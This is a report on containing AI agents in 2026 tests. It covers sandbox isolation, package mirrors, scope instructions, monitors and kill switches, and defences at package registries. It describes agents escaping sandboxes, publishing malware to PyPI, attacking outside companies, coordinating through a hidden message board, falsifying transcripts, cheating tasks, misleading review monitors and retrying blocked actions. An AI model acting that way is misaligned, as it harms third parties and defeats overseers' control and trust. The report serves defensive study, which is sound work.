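Testers cannot control who installs a harmful package or what those people's machines hold, but they can control whether an agent is able to publish one. In 2026, testers relied on sealed environments, written instructions, monitoring and the models' own training. Each of these controls failed in at least one incident, and the failure usually mattered because there was no backup control.

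### Isolation

An agent in a sealed environment cannot publish a package, open a pull request or edit a wiki, whatever it tries. As long as the isolation holds, it can therefore guarantee a limit on the harm, which instructions and training cannot do.

The isolation in Anthropic's incidents failed because nobody had checked it. Anthropic admitted in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment itself. It now asks every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to allow no internet access by default. The only outside connection should be to the model's interface, and the keys to that interface should stay outside the environment. Testers should verify all this before every evaluation.

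Such a check finds a connection that someone has left open, but it misses an opening that appears only when an agent attacks the software around it, as happened at OpenAI in July. Anthropic therefore also wants testers to have the model look for weaknesses in the test environment, first by reading the configuration and then by trying to get out. This test should run under close human supervision, without an internet connection and ideally inside a second sandbox. If the model gets out, it should stop and report it.

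Anthropic recommends doing this at length. A short trial can easily leave a rare opening undiscovered. If agents find an opening in one run out of 1,000, there is about a 90% chance that none will find it in a trial of 100 runs, but a 95% chance that at least one will in an evaluation of 3,000 runs.

Configuration errors may be more common than break-outs. When Anthropic searched its recent internal evaluations, it found no model that had broken out of its sandbox to reach forbidden outside resources. It found various misconfigurations that models had used, but none led to the compromise of an outside system.

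In August, OpenAI redrew its network boundaries so that one compromised job could not by itself open a path to the internet or to internal networks, according to SecurityWeek. Even so, on 20 September an agent working on a search task used a misconfigured network service to send questions to an outside chatbot, according to 日本時事新聞's Japanese news article *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October and added blocks in two independent layers.

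OpenAI now surrounds each job with a sandbox that limits its permissions, a virtual machine that separates it from the underlying computer, and a boundary that cuts the whole cluster off from the internet. It also has teams of its strongest models attack these barriers. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, from October, lists findings that include escapes from hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet and communication between isolated tasks. It is much better for OpenAI to find such flaws than for outsiders to find them in server logs, but the fact that it keeps finding them suggests that more remain. Researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) doubt that better security controls alone will prevent similar incidents.

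### Package copies and stand-in registries

Agents need software packages, so an otherwise sealed environment often has one opening for them to download packages. OpenAI's internal package service had an outside connection and file storage, so agents could use it to get out of the environment and to write to one another.

OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but according to METR, roughly 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files through the service between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

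Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group, writes that an OpenAI team saw agents using an improvised message board as early as May but did not understand its significance. Heavy agent activity later crashed the service. OpenAI's rebuild happened to wipe the board but evidently left agents able to write new messages. The agents then regained access to the internet. 日本時事新聞 dates a failure of the service to 4 July, and OpenAI began treating the matter as a security incident the next day.

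A read-only package copy avoids both weaknesses. The tester collects the packages in advance and puts them on a server that accepts no uploads and has no outside connection. Each run should have its own copy, because agents can learn about one another even from a record of recent downloads. METR found that agents first noticed other agents through traces in the shared cache. The main drawback is that an agent will sometimes need a package that the tester did not include. The tester can log those requests and add the missing packages before the next run.

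A read-only copy doesn't help if the task involves publishing. The tester then needs a stand-in registry, a private server that behaves like PyPI but serves uploads only to machines inside the exercise. Without one, the agent in the PyPI case could follow the route its scenario suggested only by publishing to the real registry.

No published study seems to compare tests with and without these measures, so the argument for them is based mostly on how they work. Anthropic and AISI each showed that stand-ins are practical by recreating their incidents on simulated systems, where models tried to plant malicious code that could not reach outsiders.

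Stand-ins such as fake registries make a test environment safer while its isolation holds, but they could make an agent more reckless if the isolation fails. Anthropic suspects that practice in simulations teaches models to assume they are in one. If so, an agent that has encountered many fake registries may be quicker to dismiss a real one as fake.

Testers should also check every name in a scenario. Internet standards set aside some domains, such as those ending in ".example", for documentation and testing, and a scenario that uses these cannot accidentally use a real company's domain. Package registries have no equivalent set of names. A tester could publish an empty package to hold a name, but PyPI's rules discourage this. It is better to ask the registry's administrators to block the name, or to use one that the tester already owns.

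Reserving the name would probably not have been enough to stop the agent from publishing on PyPI, since it could have used another name. But the reservation would have closed the route that the scenario suggested, and it would protect any real company whose machines already request that name.

### Instructions

Instructions take almost no effort to write, but the prompts in Anthropic's incidents contained few limits. Anthropic now asks testers to state the permitted targets, actions and network boundaries in every prompt, and to phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of claims about the environment. If someone has left a connection open, an instruction not to use it still applies, whereas a false claim that there is no connection gives the model a reason to doubt that the connection is real.

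Anthropic replayed the PyPI run from points near the harmful actions to test how well scope limits work. Researchers inserted a message telling Mythos 5 that only the systems named in its task were in scope, then varied how long ago the model had received it.

| Model turns since the reminder | Replays in which Mythos 5 stopped |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

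Anthropic suspects that the model's own recent activity creates a kind of momentum that outweighs the instruction. It saw the same pattern in the other two incidents it studied in depth. An agent may take more than 1,000 actions between reading a scope statement at the top of its prompt and publishing something, so these results give little reason to rely on such a statement.

A tester could repeat the reminder before every action, but Anthropic does not report trying this over a whole run. If the 10% failure rate applied independently to each of ten such decisions, the agent would still continue at least once in about 65% of runs.

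Hints that the system was real had even less effect on the model's actions. Just before Mythos 5 committed to its plan, such hints raised the share of replays in which it said the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went ahead stayed at around 45%. With an unambiguous notice that the host was live on the public internet, the model did not continue the upload by the original route in any replay. In 22% of those replays, however, it looked for a simulated place to publish instead, which a stand-in registry would have provided.

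That notice is less useful than it looks, because a tester can write it only if they know the connection is open, and in that case they can close the connection.

Statements about permission affected Opus 4.7's behavior more than evidence that its target was real. In replays of its attack on a real company, the model acted against the company's site about 69% of the time. With a domain record showing that the business was years old, the rate was 67%. A banner on the site forbidding access reduced the rate to 23%, and nearly all of the remaining actions were reads. A firm note from the operator reduced it to zero. Anthropic had expected the domain record to make no difference, because the model had already identified the company as real but treated it as part of the exercise.

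Instructions can also conflict with what an agent reads during its task. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a test based on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI told its model to post results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service, but the contest's instructions were to open a pull request on GitHub. The model followed the contest's instructions, spending an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox and then opening the pull request. Earlier models had given up on that step.

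OpenAI closed the pull request quickly, but other participants had already read it, and six later record-setting entries cited it. One of the six came from Opus 4.7, which another company was testing. The pull request contained a useful training method, so it did little or no harm. Harmful material would have spread just as fast from one developer's test agent to another's.

### Solvable tasks and a way to stop

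Agents often went outside their limits when they had no permitted way to succeed. METR reports that the OpenAI agents that began looking for ways to cheat had usually been given an impossible task by mistake. Anthropic's internal research model started attacking strangers only after its target machine reached its configured 24-hour limit and shut down.

Anthropic now asks its partners to confirm that each challenge is solvable in principle, and AISI is adding similar checks. A target machine can still go offline after a run starts, so the test software should also end the run if that happens.

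Giving the agent a legitimate way to give up also helps. In replays, Anthropic offered the research model a command that would end the task without penalty if the environment was broken and the model gave a valid reason. When the model had just discovered that its target was gone, it always used the command within four turns. After it had spent a long time debating whether the internet was real, it used the command within ten turns only 40% of the time. The offer works best early, before the agent has put effort into an alternative.

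The command for stopping also has to work. In Anthropic's January incident, a software fault kept the model from stopping, and it tried to give up seven more times. The harm it caused was probably among the easiest to prevent of any in 2026.

A model that is given an exit might abandon a hard task it could have solved, and so look weaker than it is. Testers can record an early exit separately from a failure and rerun the task if the model's reason for stopping was wrong.

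### Choice of model

Models differ greatly in how readily they take harmful actions under the same conditions. Anthropic tested eight of its own models in two sets of simulations. The first was the 150-run hacking exercise that had no permitted solution. The second was ordinary technical work, such as software and data engineering, that a model could not finish without probing or crossing its sandbox boundary.

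| Model | Severely harmful action in the hacking exercise | Attempt to leave the sandbox during ordinary work |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Mythos 5 stands out in the hacking exercise. The models rank differently in the two columns, so a tester who relied on either result alone could badly misjudge a model. Mythos 5.1 never tried to leave its sandbox, yet took a severely harmful action in a third of the hacking runs. Sonnet 4.6 tried to leave most often but was fairly restrained in the hacking exercise.

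Anthropic has other reasons for caution about these rates besides the automated auditor's attempts to provoke bad behaviour. Nobody knows how often real tests combine an impossible task with unclear permission. Also, in every run with severe harm, the model had expressed a belief that something was fake. Mythos 5 treated the whole environment as simulated in 76% of its harmful runs, and in the other 24% it thought the systems were real but the people were bots or actors. It was right that the people were not real, and some of their messages read as though a language model had written them, as one had. Part of its conduct may therefore reflect an accurate reading of the test.

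Replays of the real incidents partly avoid that problem. At the point where Mythos 5 committed to publishing the package, Opus 5 declined to continue in every replay, Mythos 5.1 in about 85%, and Mythos 5 itself in about 23%. But at the point where the research model began attacking its neighbours, Opus 5 almost never declined. These replays covered a single turn and started from another model's actions, so they are weak evidence of how Opus 5 would behave in a full run of its own.

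Training appears to explain part of the difference. Anthropic took a copy of Mythos 5 from midway through its training and trained it on more tasks that reward respect for limits. In simulated tests, this copy averaged about 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, while the released model averaged about 4.1. In a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack, none of the eight models attacked the platform, but a model that Anthropic had deliberately trained on tasks with exploitable flaws attacked it in 38% of runs.

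Choosing a safer model is of limited use to evaluators, because they usually have to test the newest one. Newer models are not always safer, since AISI's simulations found more attacks on outsiders from GPT-6 Astra than from OpenAI's earlier models. A developer can run a new model through simulations first, and until those results are in, testers should assume the highest rate of such attacks seen in any comparable model.

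### Monitoring

A monitor can block an action before it runs, stop an agent after it has acted, or review the record later. The difference matters when an agent publishes a package, because stopping the agent afterward does not withdraw the package.

After the incidents, Anthropic built a monitor for its own evaluations that detects attempts to probe or escape the environment, as well as unexpected internet access. The monitor blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic says its new blocking monitors reliably catch the behaviour seen in the incidents, but it gives no detection rate. It built them with those incidents in mind, so they may do less well on new kinds of escape.

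Anthropic also tested monitors that it had built for other purposes. The cyber classifiers are the filters on its released models. Auto mode checks each action in Claude Code, its programming tool, before the action runs. In the later review, one model reads another's record, and a second stage filters the alerts.

| Monitor | Mythos 5 on PyPI | Opus 4.7 against a real company | Internal research model |
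| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cyber classifiers | Over 40% of turns flagged | Over 40% | Over 40% |
| Auto mode | 66% of actions blocked | 55% | 7% |
| Later review | About 1% of actions flagged | About 50% during the attack | Caught, no rate given |

The cyber classifiers look like the most effective control here, but they would have ended the test before it began because they reacted to the prompt's description of a hacking exercise. A monitor for a hacking test needs the test's scope to tell permitted attacks from forbidden ones. Anthropic now asks its partners to use monitors that are given the scope, alert a human when a run leaves it, and end that run automatically.

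Auto mode blocked few of the research model's actions, perhaps because they looked like a normal exercise. When auto mode blocked an action by Mythos 5, the model often tried a slightly different version of it. Anthropic saw only simple variations and thinks auto mode would broadly have remained effective, though it tested this in few trials.

The later review would probably have missed the PyPI case, because Mythos 5's written reasoning misled it. It did catch the research model, but Anthropic doubts it would have if the model had not noticed the harm and written about it. A monitor that depends on an agent's account of its own actions can therefore fail when that account is misleading or leaves out the harm. Anthropic plans to make its own monitor harder to mislead.

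The record of an agent's actions is sometimes unreliable. METR found that agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, making them show a different command from the one that ran. All the cases it saw were small, and the agents were trying to fool an automated scorer rather than people. Still, a tester should record network traffic separately, on machines that the agent cannot reach.

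Monitoring also has to cover evaluations. Anthropic had spent months extending monitoring to its internal coding agents, but for evaluations it mostly reviewed a sample of transcripts afterwards. Anthropic wrote that "what this work missed was evaluations", above all those run by third parties.

Detection is of little use if nobody can act on it quickly. In OpenAI's September breach, monitoring detected the behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the job. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* reports that the kill switch failed. OpenAI has since built a central control that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, whether or not the researcher's own program has a stop function. The output also stops if the control itself fails.

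Even a 35-second delay is too long when an agent uploads to a popular package. At the average rate of the March attack on LiteLLM, machines would download about 450 copies in that time, and the downloads would continue after the agent stopped. Only blocking uploads to public systems in advance can limit the harm.

### Changes at AISI, Anthropic and OpenAI

All three organisations have moved away from open internet access. AISI announced in August that it was building fine-grained network controls into its simulated networks and adding monitoring that can flag or block an action during a run. Internet access had been the default in AISI's hacking tests, but staff now have to justify it for each evaluation.

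Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, the day it began its review, and has since resumed them under the new rules. For unreleased models, the August rules still allow tests with internet access if Anthropic and the evaluator can show that they would reliably detect and halt a run that left its scope. Anthropic became stricter about its own tests on 9 October. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Claude had submitted real forms and worked around site restrictions, and that Anthropic cut live web access for internal evaluations. Some of those cases occurred outside hacking tests, so a rule limited to hacking would have missed them.

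OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, divides a model's life into research, internal use and public release. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, because it does not think alignment alone can yet prevent harm. OpenAI notes that research can involve very large groups of agents, including 10,000 working on a single mathematical problem, and that most of their actions run without a person looking at them.

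Isolation ends when OpenAI's staff begin to use the model for real work. The model can then reach the internet and the company's Slack and source code, which OpenAI regards as a large change in risk, according to 日本時事新聞. The model must first pass tests of its alignment and of how easily people can monitor it. OpenAI also monitors all use of the model and restores the filters against hacking. Internal use is still partly a test, because OpenAI uses it to decide whether to release the model. A model that behaved well in isolation could still publish something harmful at this stage, when the protections are its training, the filters and the monitors.

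OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* also proposes that developers set out a structured safety argument before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from trial and reward. It calls the full version an aspiration. Even a short version would be useful for a test if it named each barrier that has to hold and what an agent could reach if that barrier failed.

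### Realism against containment

The main objection to isolation is that it may make a model look less capable than it is, which is partly why AISI gave its agents an open connection. This concern is reasonable because a developer that underestimates its model may release it with safeguards that are too weak, and the resulting harm could be far greater than anything a test agent has done.

The size of the understatement is unknown. No one appears to have published a comparison of the same models on the same challenge with and without a live connection. METR's investigation at OpenAI was about how agents behaved and cooperated, so it doesn't provide one.

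Agents can do much of what they use the internet for without a live connection. Besides supplying tools in advance, a tester can provide a stored version of the web. *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* (Kitson, 2026) reports that OpenAI now does this for its models. An agent can search and read the stored pages but cannot edit the originals, so an episode like the one on DseWiki could not happen through the copy. The copy will be out of date and lack some pages, which matters for a task about recent events but much less for one about breaking into a fictional company.

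An open connection can also distort the measurement it is meant to improve. METR reports that agents on the message board found, within hours, a general way to produce the secret text for their tasks without solving them. Together they also reached milestones that none could have reached alone. A score from such a run would mix one agent's skill with cheating and with help from hundreds of others. Cheating and cooperation are worth measuring separately, and a tester can do so by putting many agents on a sealed network.

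The objection is stronger when a test is meant to show how a model will behave rather than what it can do. Believing that a target is simulated doesn't make an agent worse at hacking it, so a sealed test can still measure skill. But that belief seems to change how willing an agent is to cause harm. Anthropic's pre-release checks had given it no warning of misconduct as severe as it found on PyPI, and AISI learned how far an agent would go to deceive a maintainer because the maintainer was real. Later simulations have reproduced much of that behaviour, but the newer models often suspect they are in a simulation.

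Sealing a test off from the internet loses real information about the agent, but that does not justify a live connection. The people a live test could harm have not agreed to take part, and a test of whether an agent will harm them can give a clear answer only if it does. Testers can treat the skill score from a sealed test as a minimum and choose safeguards that would hold against an agent more skilled by some margin. An evaluator who thinks the margin is too wide can narrow it by adding tools and stored pages to the sealed test, and would need to show that these had failed before asking for open internet access.

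## Controls at registries and at those who install

When a tester's controls fail, the remaining defences are run by people who had no part in the test. The earlier these defences act, the less damage there is to repair. Registries can block a harmful package, and programmers can avoid installing it or keep valuable credentials out of its reach. Maintainers and wiki moderators can refuse or reverse a harmful change.

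### Checks on new accounts

An agent needs an account before it can publish a package. PyPI's *Prohibiting Outlook email domains* (2024) lists obstacles for newcomers, including a captcha, a verified email address, rate limits and a ban on known throw-away email providers. The ban worked well until someone used ordinary Outlook and Hotmail addresses to register accounts for more than 160 projects. PyPI then blocked both domains, but readmitted them in 2026 after improving its checks on individual addresses.

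A registry can also miss a campaign in progress. PyPI learned of the 2025 mass registrations from a user whose language model had recommended a nonexistent project.

These checks delay an agent more reliably than they stop it. The agent in the PyPI case spent about 475 actions trying to get an account. If it worked at an even pace, those actions took between two and a half and eight and a half hours of its run. The delay would have been useful if someone had been reading the agent's log.

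In 2025, PyPI also began to flag new projects whose names resemble existing ones. This check may miss a package like the test agent's, because the agent took the name from a document in the exercise and no package of that name existed.

### Automated scanning

PyPI introduced a malware scanner in 2020 and switched it off two years later, after it produced an overwhelming number of false alarms. For *A Benchmark Comparison of Python Malware Detection Approaches* (2022), Vu, Newman and Meyers interviewed two members of PyPI's maintainer community and an academic researcher to find out what a usable scanner would need. An administrator was willing to spend about 20 minutes a week on malware reports and considered even a 0.01% false-alarm rate too high.

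PyPI was receiving about 20,000 releases a week, so a false-positive rate of 0.01% would mean only two false alarms a week. But administrators were already removing about 20 malicious packages a week, which at a minute each took up all 20 minutes they had. The tools that Vu and colleagues tested wrongly flagged between 15% and 97% of harmless packages. Even the lowest of these rates would have meant about 3,000 false alarms a week, or 50 hours of work.

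Newer detectors are much more accurate.

| Detector | Packages checked | Malicious packages found | False alarms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *MalGuard* | 64,348 new on PyPI | 113 | 31 (0.05%) |
| *One Detector Fits All* | 91,949 new on PyPI | 2.48 a day | 2.18 a day (0.09%) |
| CHASE, by Toda and Mori | 2,500 harmless, 500 malicious | 98.4% of the 500 | 2 (0.08%) |

Only CHASE has a known detection rate, because nobody knows how many malicious packages the other two missed. An older test suggests the number can be large. Sejfia and Schäfer's best classifier found just over 40% of the malicious packages in a set where they already knew which packages were malicious.

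CHASE divides the analysis of each package among several language models. Its results look better than they would on a real registry, since a sixth of its test packages were malicious, compared with roughly one in 1,000 on PyPI. Among 100,000 packages at PyPI's rate, CHASE would catch about 98 of the 100 malicious ones and wrongly flag about 80 harmless ones, so only 55% of its alarms would be right. The false-alarm rate is also uncertain, with a 95% interval from about 0.01% to 0.29%, because it is based on only two wrongly flagged packages.

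CHASE took a median of 4.5 minutes per package on one high-end graphics processor. The sample in *One Detector Fits All* averaged about 2,500 packages a day. If the average time is close to the median, CHASE would need about eight such processors running constantly to keep up.

None of these detectors clearly meets the standard that PyPI's administrators set in 2022. At a minute per alarm, checking the 4.7 daily alarms from *One Detector Fits All* would take 33 minutes a week, which is manageable for a paid employee but more than a volunteer was willing to give. The work also grows with the registry, as rushter points out in *PyPI packages are increasing rapidly*. Larson (2026) reports in *PSF Security Engineer Update (PyCon US 2026)* that PyPI gets more than 900 new projects a day.

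Outside security companies therefore still do much of the scanning, and Vu and colleagues considered this arrangement the malware check that worked. The companies have their own reasons to search and filter out false alarms before reporting anything to PyPI.

### Quarantine

A registry that can only delete a package has to be nearly certain before it acts. PyPI's *Project Quarantine* (2024) describes deletion as almost irrevocable. Administrators can rebuild some of the records, but this takes so long that they do it only in a catastrophe.

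Quarantine is a milder step. The project stays in PyPI's database, but installers cannot find it and its owner cannot change it. An administrator can later restore or delete the project. Yanking a release marks it as withdrawn but still lets installers fetch it, so it is too weak a response to malware.

Between August and December 2024, PyPI quarantined about 140 projects and restored only one. That project had contained deliberately unreadable code, which PyPI forbids, and its owner corrected the problem.

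Administrators can reverse a quarantine, so software can impose one before an administrator has looked at the package. In 2024, PyPI was considering a rule for automatic quarantine that would require two reports from trusted researchers, or one from a trusted researcher and one from an ordinary user. By 2026 it had an automatic system, which it credits with the quarantine of Telnyx. For LiteLLM, 13 reports from ordinary users sped up the response.

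A mistaken quarantine can still disrupt many installs. Machines normally install LiteLLM about 1,700 times a minute, so quarantining it by mistake for an hour would disrupt about 100,000 installs. In 2024, PyPI's quarantine applied to a whole project, including its safe older releases. The Hacker News (2026) reports that PyPI quarantined two malicious versions of Microsoft's agent-framework package in November, so PyPI may now be able to quarantine individual releases.

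The risk of disruption is much lower for a new package because it has no established users. PyPI can therefore reasonably act on weaker evidence against a package like the test agent's than against a popular one.

### Fixed versions and install-time code

Quarantine does nothing for someone who has already installed the package, so programmers need defences of their own. A lock file with checksums prevents new code from arriving until the programmer chooses to update. Fixing the version number without a checksum gives weaker protection. On PyPI, anyone with a project's credentials could previously add a file to an old release, and a user who had fixed that version might have received it. PyPI now blocks this once a release is 14 days old (*Releases now reject new files after 14 days*, 2026). The change inconvenienced few publishers. Of the 15,000 packages PyPI checked, only 56 had added support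 for the newest version of Python to a release more than 14 days old.

npm's installer now blocks install scripts by default, which stops malware that would run before anyone uses the package. Toda and Mori cite an earlier study in which 87.6% of malicious packages ran their code either during installation or when a program first loaded them. Blocking install scripts stops only those that run it during installation. Datadog's *The case for dependency cooldowns in a post-axios world* (2026) warns that malware takes longer to discover if it does not run on installation, so blocking install scripts may also make the remaining malware harder to find.

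Installers can also check where a release came from. pnpm, an alternative installer for npm packages, has an optional rule that refuses a release if it carries weaker proof of origin than an earlier one. In *A Difference Without a Distinction*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) replayed the rule on 41 malicious releases from 12 attacks that used stolen credentials, and the rule flagged 17. It also blocked installation of 1.6% of popular packages and 7.6% of recently updated ones. A single legitimate security fix, which a maintainer had published by hand, caused 14 of the 16 failures among popular packages. The rule can't help with a test agent's new package, because there is no earlier release to compare it with.

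### Install cooldowns

An install cooldown makes an installer ignore any release younger than a set age. If someone discovers malware in a release and the registry blocks it before it reaches that age, the installer never fetches it.

The analyses of past attacks agree that even a short delay would have avoided most of them.

| Delay | Attacks examined | Result | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
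| 12 hours | axios and s1ngularity | Avoided both | Datadog |
| 1 day | 41 malicious releases from 12 attacks | Avoided 36 releases | Santos-Grueiro |
| 7 days | The same 41 releases | Avoided 40 releases | Santos-Grueiro |
| 7 days | 10 attacks | Avoided 8 attacks | Woodruff, cited in *package managers need to cool down* |

The figures of 40 of 41 and eight of ten differ partly because the first is a count of releases and the second is a count of attacks. The five releases that a one-day delay would have let through came from two attacks, so the delay would have fully avoided ten of the 12 attacks. Santos-Grueiro could not count one release as avoided under a seven-day delay because its removal time is unknown. The samples also differ because Santos-Grueiro included only attacks that used stolen credentials to publish under an existing name.

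Both analyses probably overstate the benefit because they cover only discovered attacks. They are also reconstructions rather than measurements of what happened to people who waited. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (2026) examines who uses cooldowns, as a basis for later studies of how well they work.

Five JavaScript tools added cooldowns between September 2025 and February 2026, and Python's three main installers now have them too. Most of these tools let users decide whether to use a cooldown. Willison quotes GitHub's announcement that Dependabot now waits three days by default before proposing a routine update. *package managers need to cool down* found no discussion of the feature for Maven, Gradle or Swift's package manager. Before the defaults changed, Datadog found that half of the organisations it studied had used at least one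 dependency within a day of its release.

Santos-Grueiro explains that pnpm's default one-day cooldown is loose, meaning that it accepts a release less than a day old if no older one meets the request. It would therefore let through a test agent's brand-new package, which has no older versions. A strict cooldown would refuse the package, and pnpm users get one by setting the delay themselves.

Waiting to install new releases also delays fixes for known flaws, which attackers may already be exploiting, so Dependabot exempts security updates from the wait. A commenter in *We should all be using dependency cooldowns*, a discussion among programmers, objects that this gives attackers a reason to target the exempt releases.

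### If everyone waits

Paterson argues in *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* that cooldowns work only because other people do not use them. Those people install the malware first, suffer the attack and raise the alarm. By this argument, if everybody waited, nobody would find the malware until the delay ended.

The usual reply is that scanners do not wait. The evidence supports it for many attacks:

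- The security company Socket flagged the malicious axios release about six minutes after publication, according to Heffner, in *patch fast let it bake*.
- Trusted reporters triggered the quarantine of Telnyx.
- Eight security companies reported on the attack on Microsoft's agent-framework package, though it is unclear which of them found it first.
- The 15 systems that ran the test agent's package apparently all belonged to security vendors.

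The axios evidence is less firm than it looks because Heffner is a secondary source and Datadog puts the discovery at about three hours after release. Both accounts may be right if Socket's system raised an automatic alert long before the attack became widely known. In that case, most of the delay was between the alert and the removal, and a cooldown would have covered that time.

Other cases support Paterson. FutureSearch reported the LiteLLM attack after the malware reached one of its own machines. The same discussion among programmers mentions the back door in xz, a compression tool, which a user of a test version of Debian Linux found after noticing slow logins. Scanners seem to find crude malware quickly, but the people affected still discover some of the subtler attacks.

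Even so, universal waiting would not make such attacks worse. If everyone set a three-day cooldown, an attack that scanners exposed within that time would reach nobody. Attacks that only a victim would notice would start three days later and do about as much damage as before. The main drawback is that ordinary improvements would also arrive later.

Paterson's complaint about fairness is harder to answer, because when only some people wait to install a new release, the others take the risk for them. He proposes that the registry hold every new release for a few days before distributing it. Debian already does something similar, holding a new version for two to ten days before moving it from its "unstable" collection to "testing". Under Paterson's proposal, scanners could examine the package during the wait, and the registry could tell the project's maintainers that a release was coming, which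 would give them time to object if an intruder had uploaded it.

A two-day upload queue would have outlasted the longest run in Anthropic's incidents, so no ordinary user could have installed the package before the run ended. npm's scan before publication already creates a very short queue. PyPI may move in the same direction, since Larson (2026) lists "staged releases" among its plans in *Alpha-Omega × Python Software Foundation (PyCon US 2026 Sponsor Presentation)*.

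The agent's package harmed only one party, a scanner, and a queue would not have protected it. Scanners have to run new packages to find out whether the packages are safe, so a cooldown doesn't protect them either.

### Scanners with nothing to steal

Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic Incident*, describes how the security company StepSecurity examines packages by running each one in a fresh sandbox, which it then destroys. The sandbox contains no customer data and no credentials for the company's own systems. A separate monitor records every process and every outgoing connection.

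The rule about credentials would have prevented the worst harm from the test agent's package, because the malware would have found no credentials to steal. A scanner doesn't need credentials to deliver its results, because the computer that runs the sandbox can collect the results from outside.

StepSecurity sells products based on these ideas, so Sharma has a commercial reason to recommend them. But the advice about credentials doesn't require a particular product, and it applies beyond scanners. *on dependency cooldowns* (insanitybit, 2025) reviews past attacks and argues that programs should have separate permissions for using the network and for reading secrets. Companies can apply the same separation to their build servers. Unlike a cooldown, it works against malware of any age.

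### Human review and restoration

Some systems require a person to approve a change before it reaches users. Homebrew, a package manager for Mac and Linux computers, requires a maintainer to merge each update. This makes automatic spread much less likely, but the protection depends on the reviewer's attention, as AISI's case showed.

A project can reduce the burden by restricting what new accounts may do. The AISI agent's GitHub accounts were days old, so even a one-week minimum age would have kept them from opening the pull request or posting support for it during the run. An age limit is better than the stricter rule of allowing only past contributors to participate, which would also have excluded Demir, the student who exposed the attack.

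On DseWiki, a limit on edits across the whole site would have worked much better than a limit per account. The agents made about 17,000 edits under 3,700 names, an average of fewer than five per name, so a limit of ten edits per account would have made little difference. A site-wide maximum of 20 edits a day would have kept the busiest week to at most 140 edits instead of about 13,000. Such a limit would hardly affect a site that normally receives two edits a year, but a busy wiki could not use one.

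Restoration is also easier on a quiet site. The moderator of a dormant wiki can restore the whole site to the day before the agents arrived, if the software keeps a backup or a full history. At DseWiki's usual pace, the 40 days of agent activity would have included about 0.2 genuine edits, so restoring the site would probably have erased nothing of value. On a busy wiki, the moderator would have to separate the agents' edits from everyone else's. A list of account names from the tester would make this much faster.

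### Notice and payment

Registries' existing rules cover a tester whose agent publishes malware. Sejfia and Schäfer note that npm's content policy makes no exception for malicious behaviour that the publisher describes as research. PyPI's use policy, quoted in *New T&C*, a thread on Python's discussion forum, allows PyPI to suspend accounts and remove content. Both policies predate the incidents of 2026 and apply to anyone who publishes.

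A tester can also use the ordinary reporting routes. PyPI's *Malware Reporting Evolved* (2024) describes a button on each project's page that lets any logged-in user report malware. Sharma writes that Anthropic notified PyPI's team and gave it technical details for identifying the package. PyPI had removed the package several days earlier.

Late notice was still useful because only the tester's logs record everything the agent did, including where it sent stolen data. Companies the agent had not harmed also needed some of this information. After Anthropic's disclosure, several people asked StepSecurity whether it was the unnamed victim, and StepSecurity had to ask Anthropic to confirm in writing that it was not.

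OpenAI said in September that the industry had no clear standard for reporting such episodes. A short, workable standard could require the tester to contact the platform as soon as it noticed a harmful write, without waiting to find out why the agent had acted. The tester would then provide a full list of accounts, packages, messages and copied credentials, and name a person who could stop the agents. The platform would provide a contact who could quarantine a package at any hour. PyPI may need more staff for this, since it still has only one full-time safety engineer, according to Python Developer Tooling Handbook's *pypi exabyte year one person safety team*.

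The tester should also pay for the clean-up, since it chose to run a test that left other people with the work. The amounts are often small for an AI developer. At $50 an hour, the 47 to 283 hours estimated earlier for cleaning up DseWiki would cost about $2,400 to $14,000, though replacing a company's credentials could cost much more.

Anthropic has committed $1.5 million over two years to the Python Software Foundation, which runs PyPI. According to daily.dev's *Anthropic invests $1.5 million in the Python Software Foundation*, part of this will pay for automatic malware detection and a collection of malware samples for testing it. Paterson suggests also raising money for prevention by charging companies for a faster human review when they want a release to leave the upload queue early.

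AI developers could also let registries use their models for free. Toda and Mori built CHASE from small models they could run themselves, because commercial ones would have cost too much at PyPI's volume. Free use of a stronger model would remove that cost, and developers could first test the scanner on packages that their own agents had written inside sealed environments.
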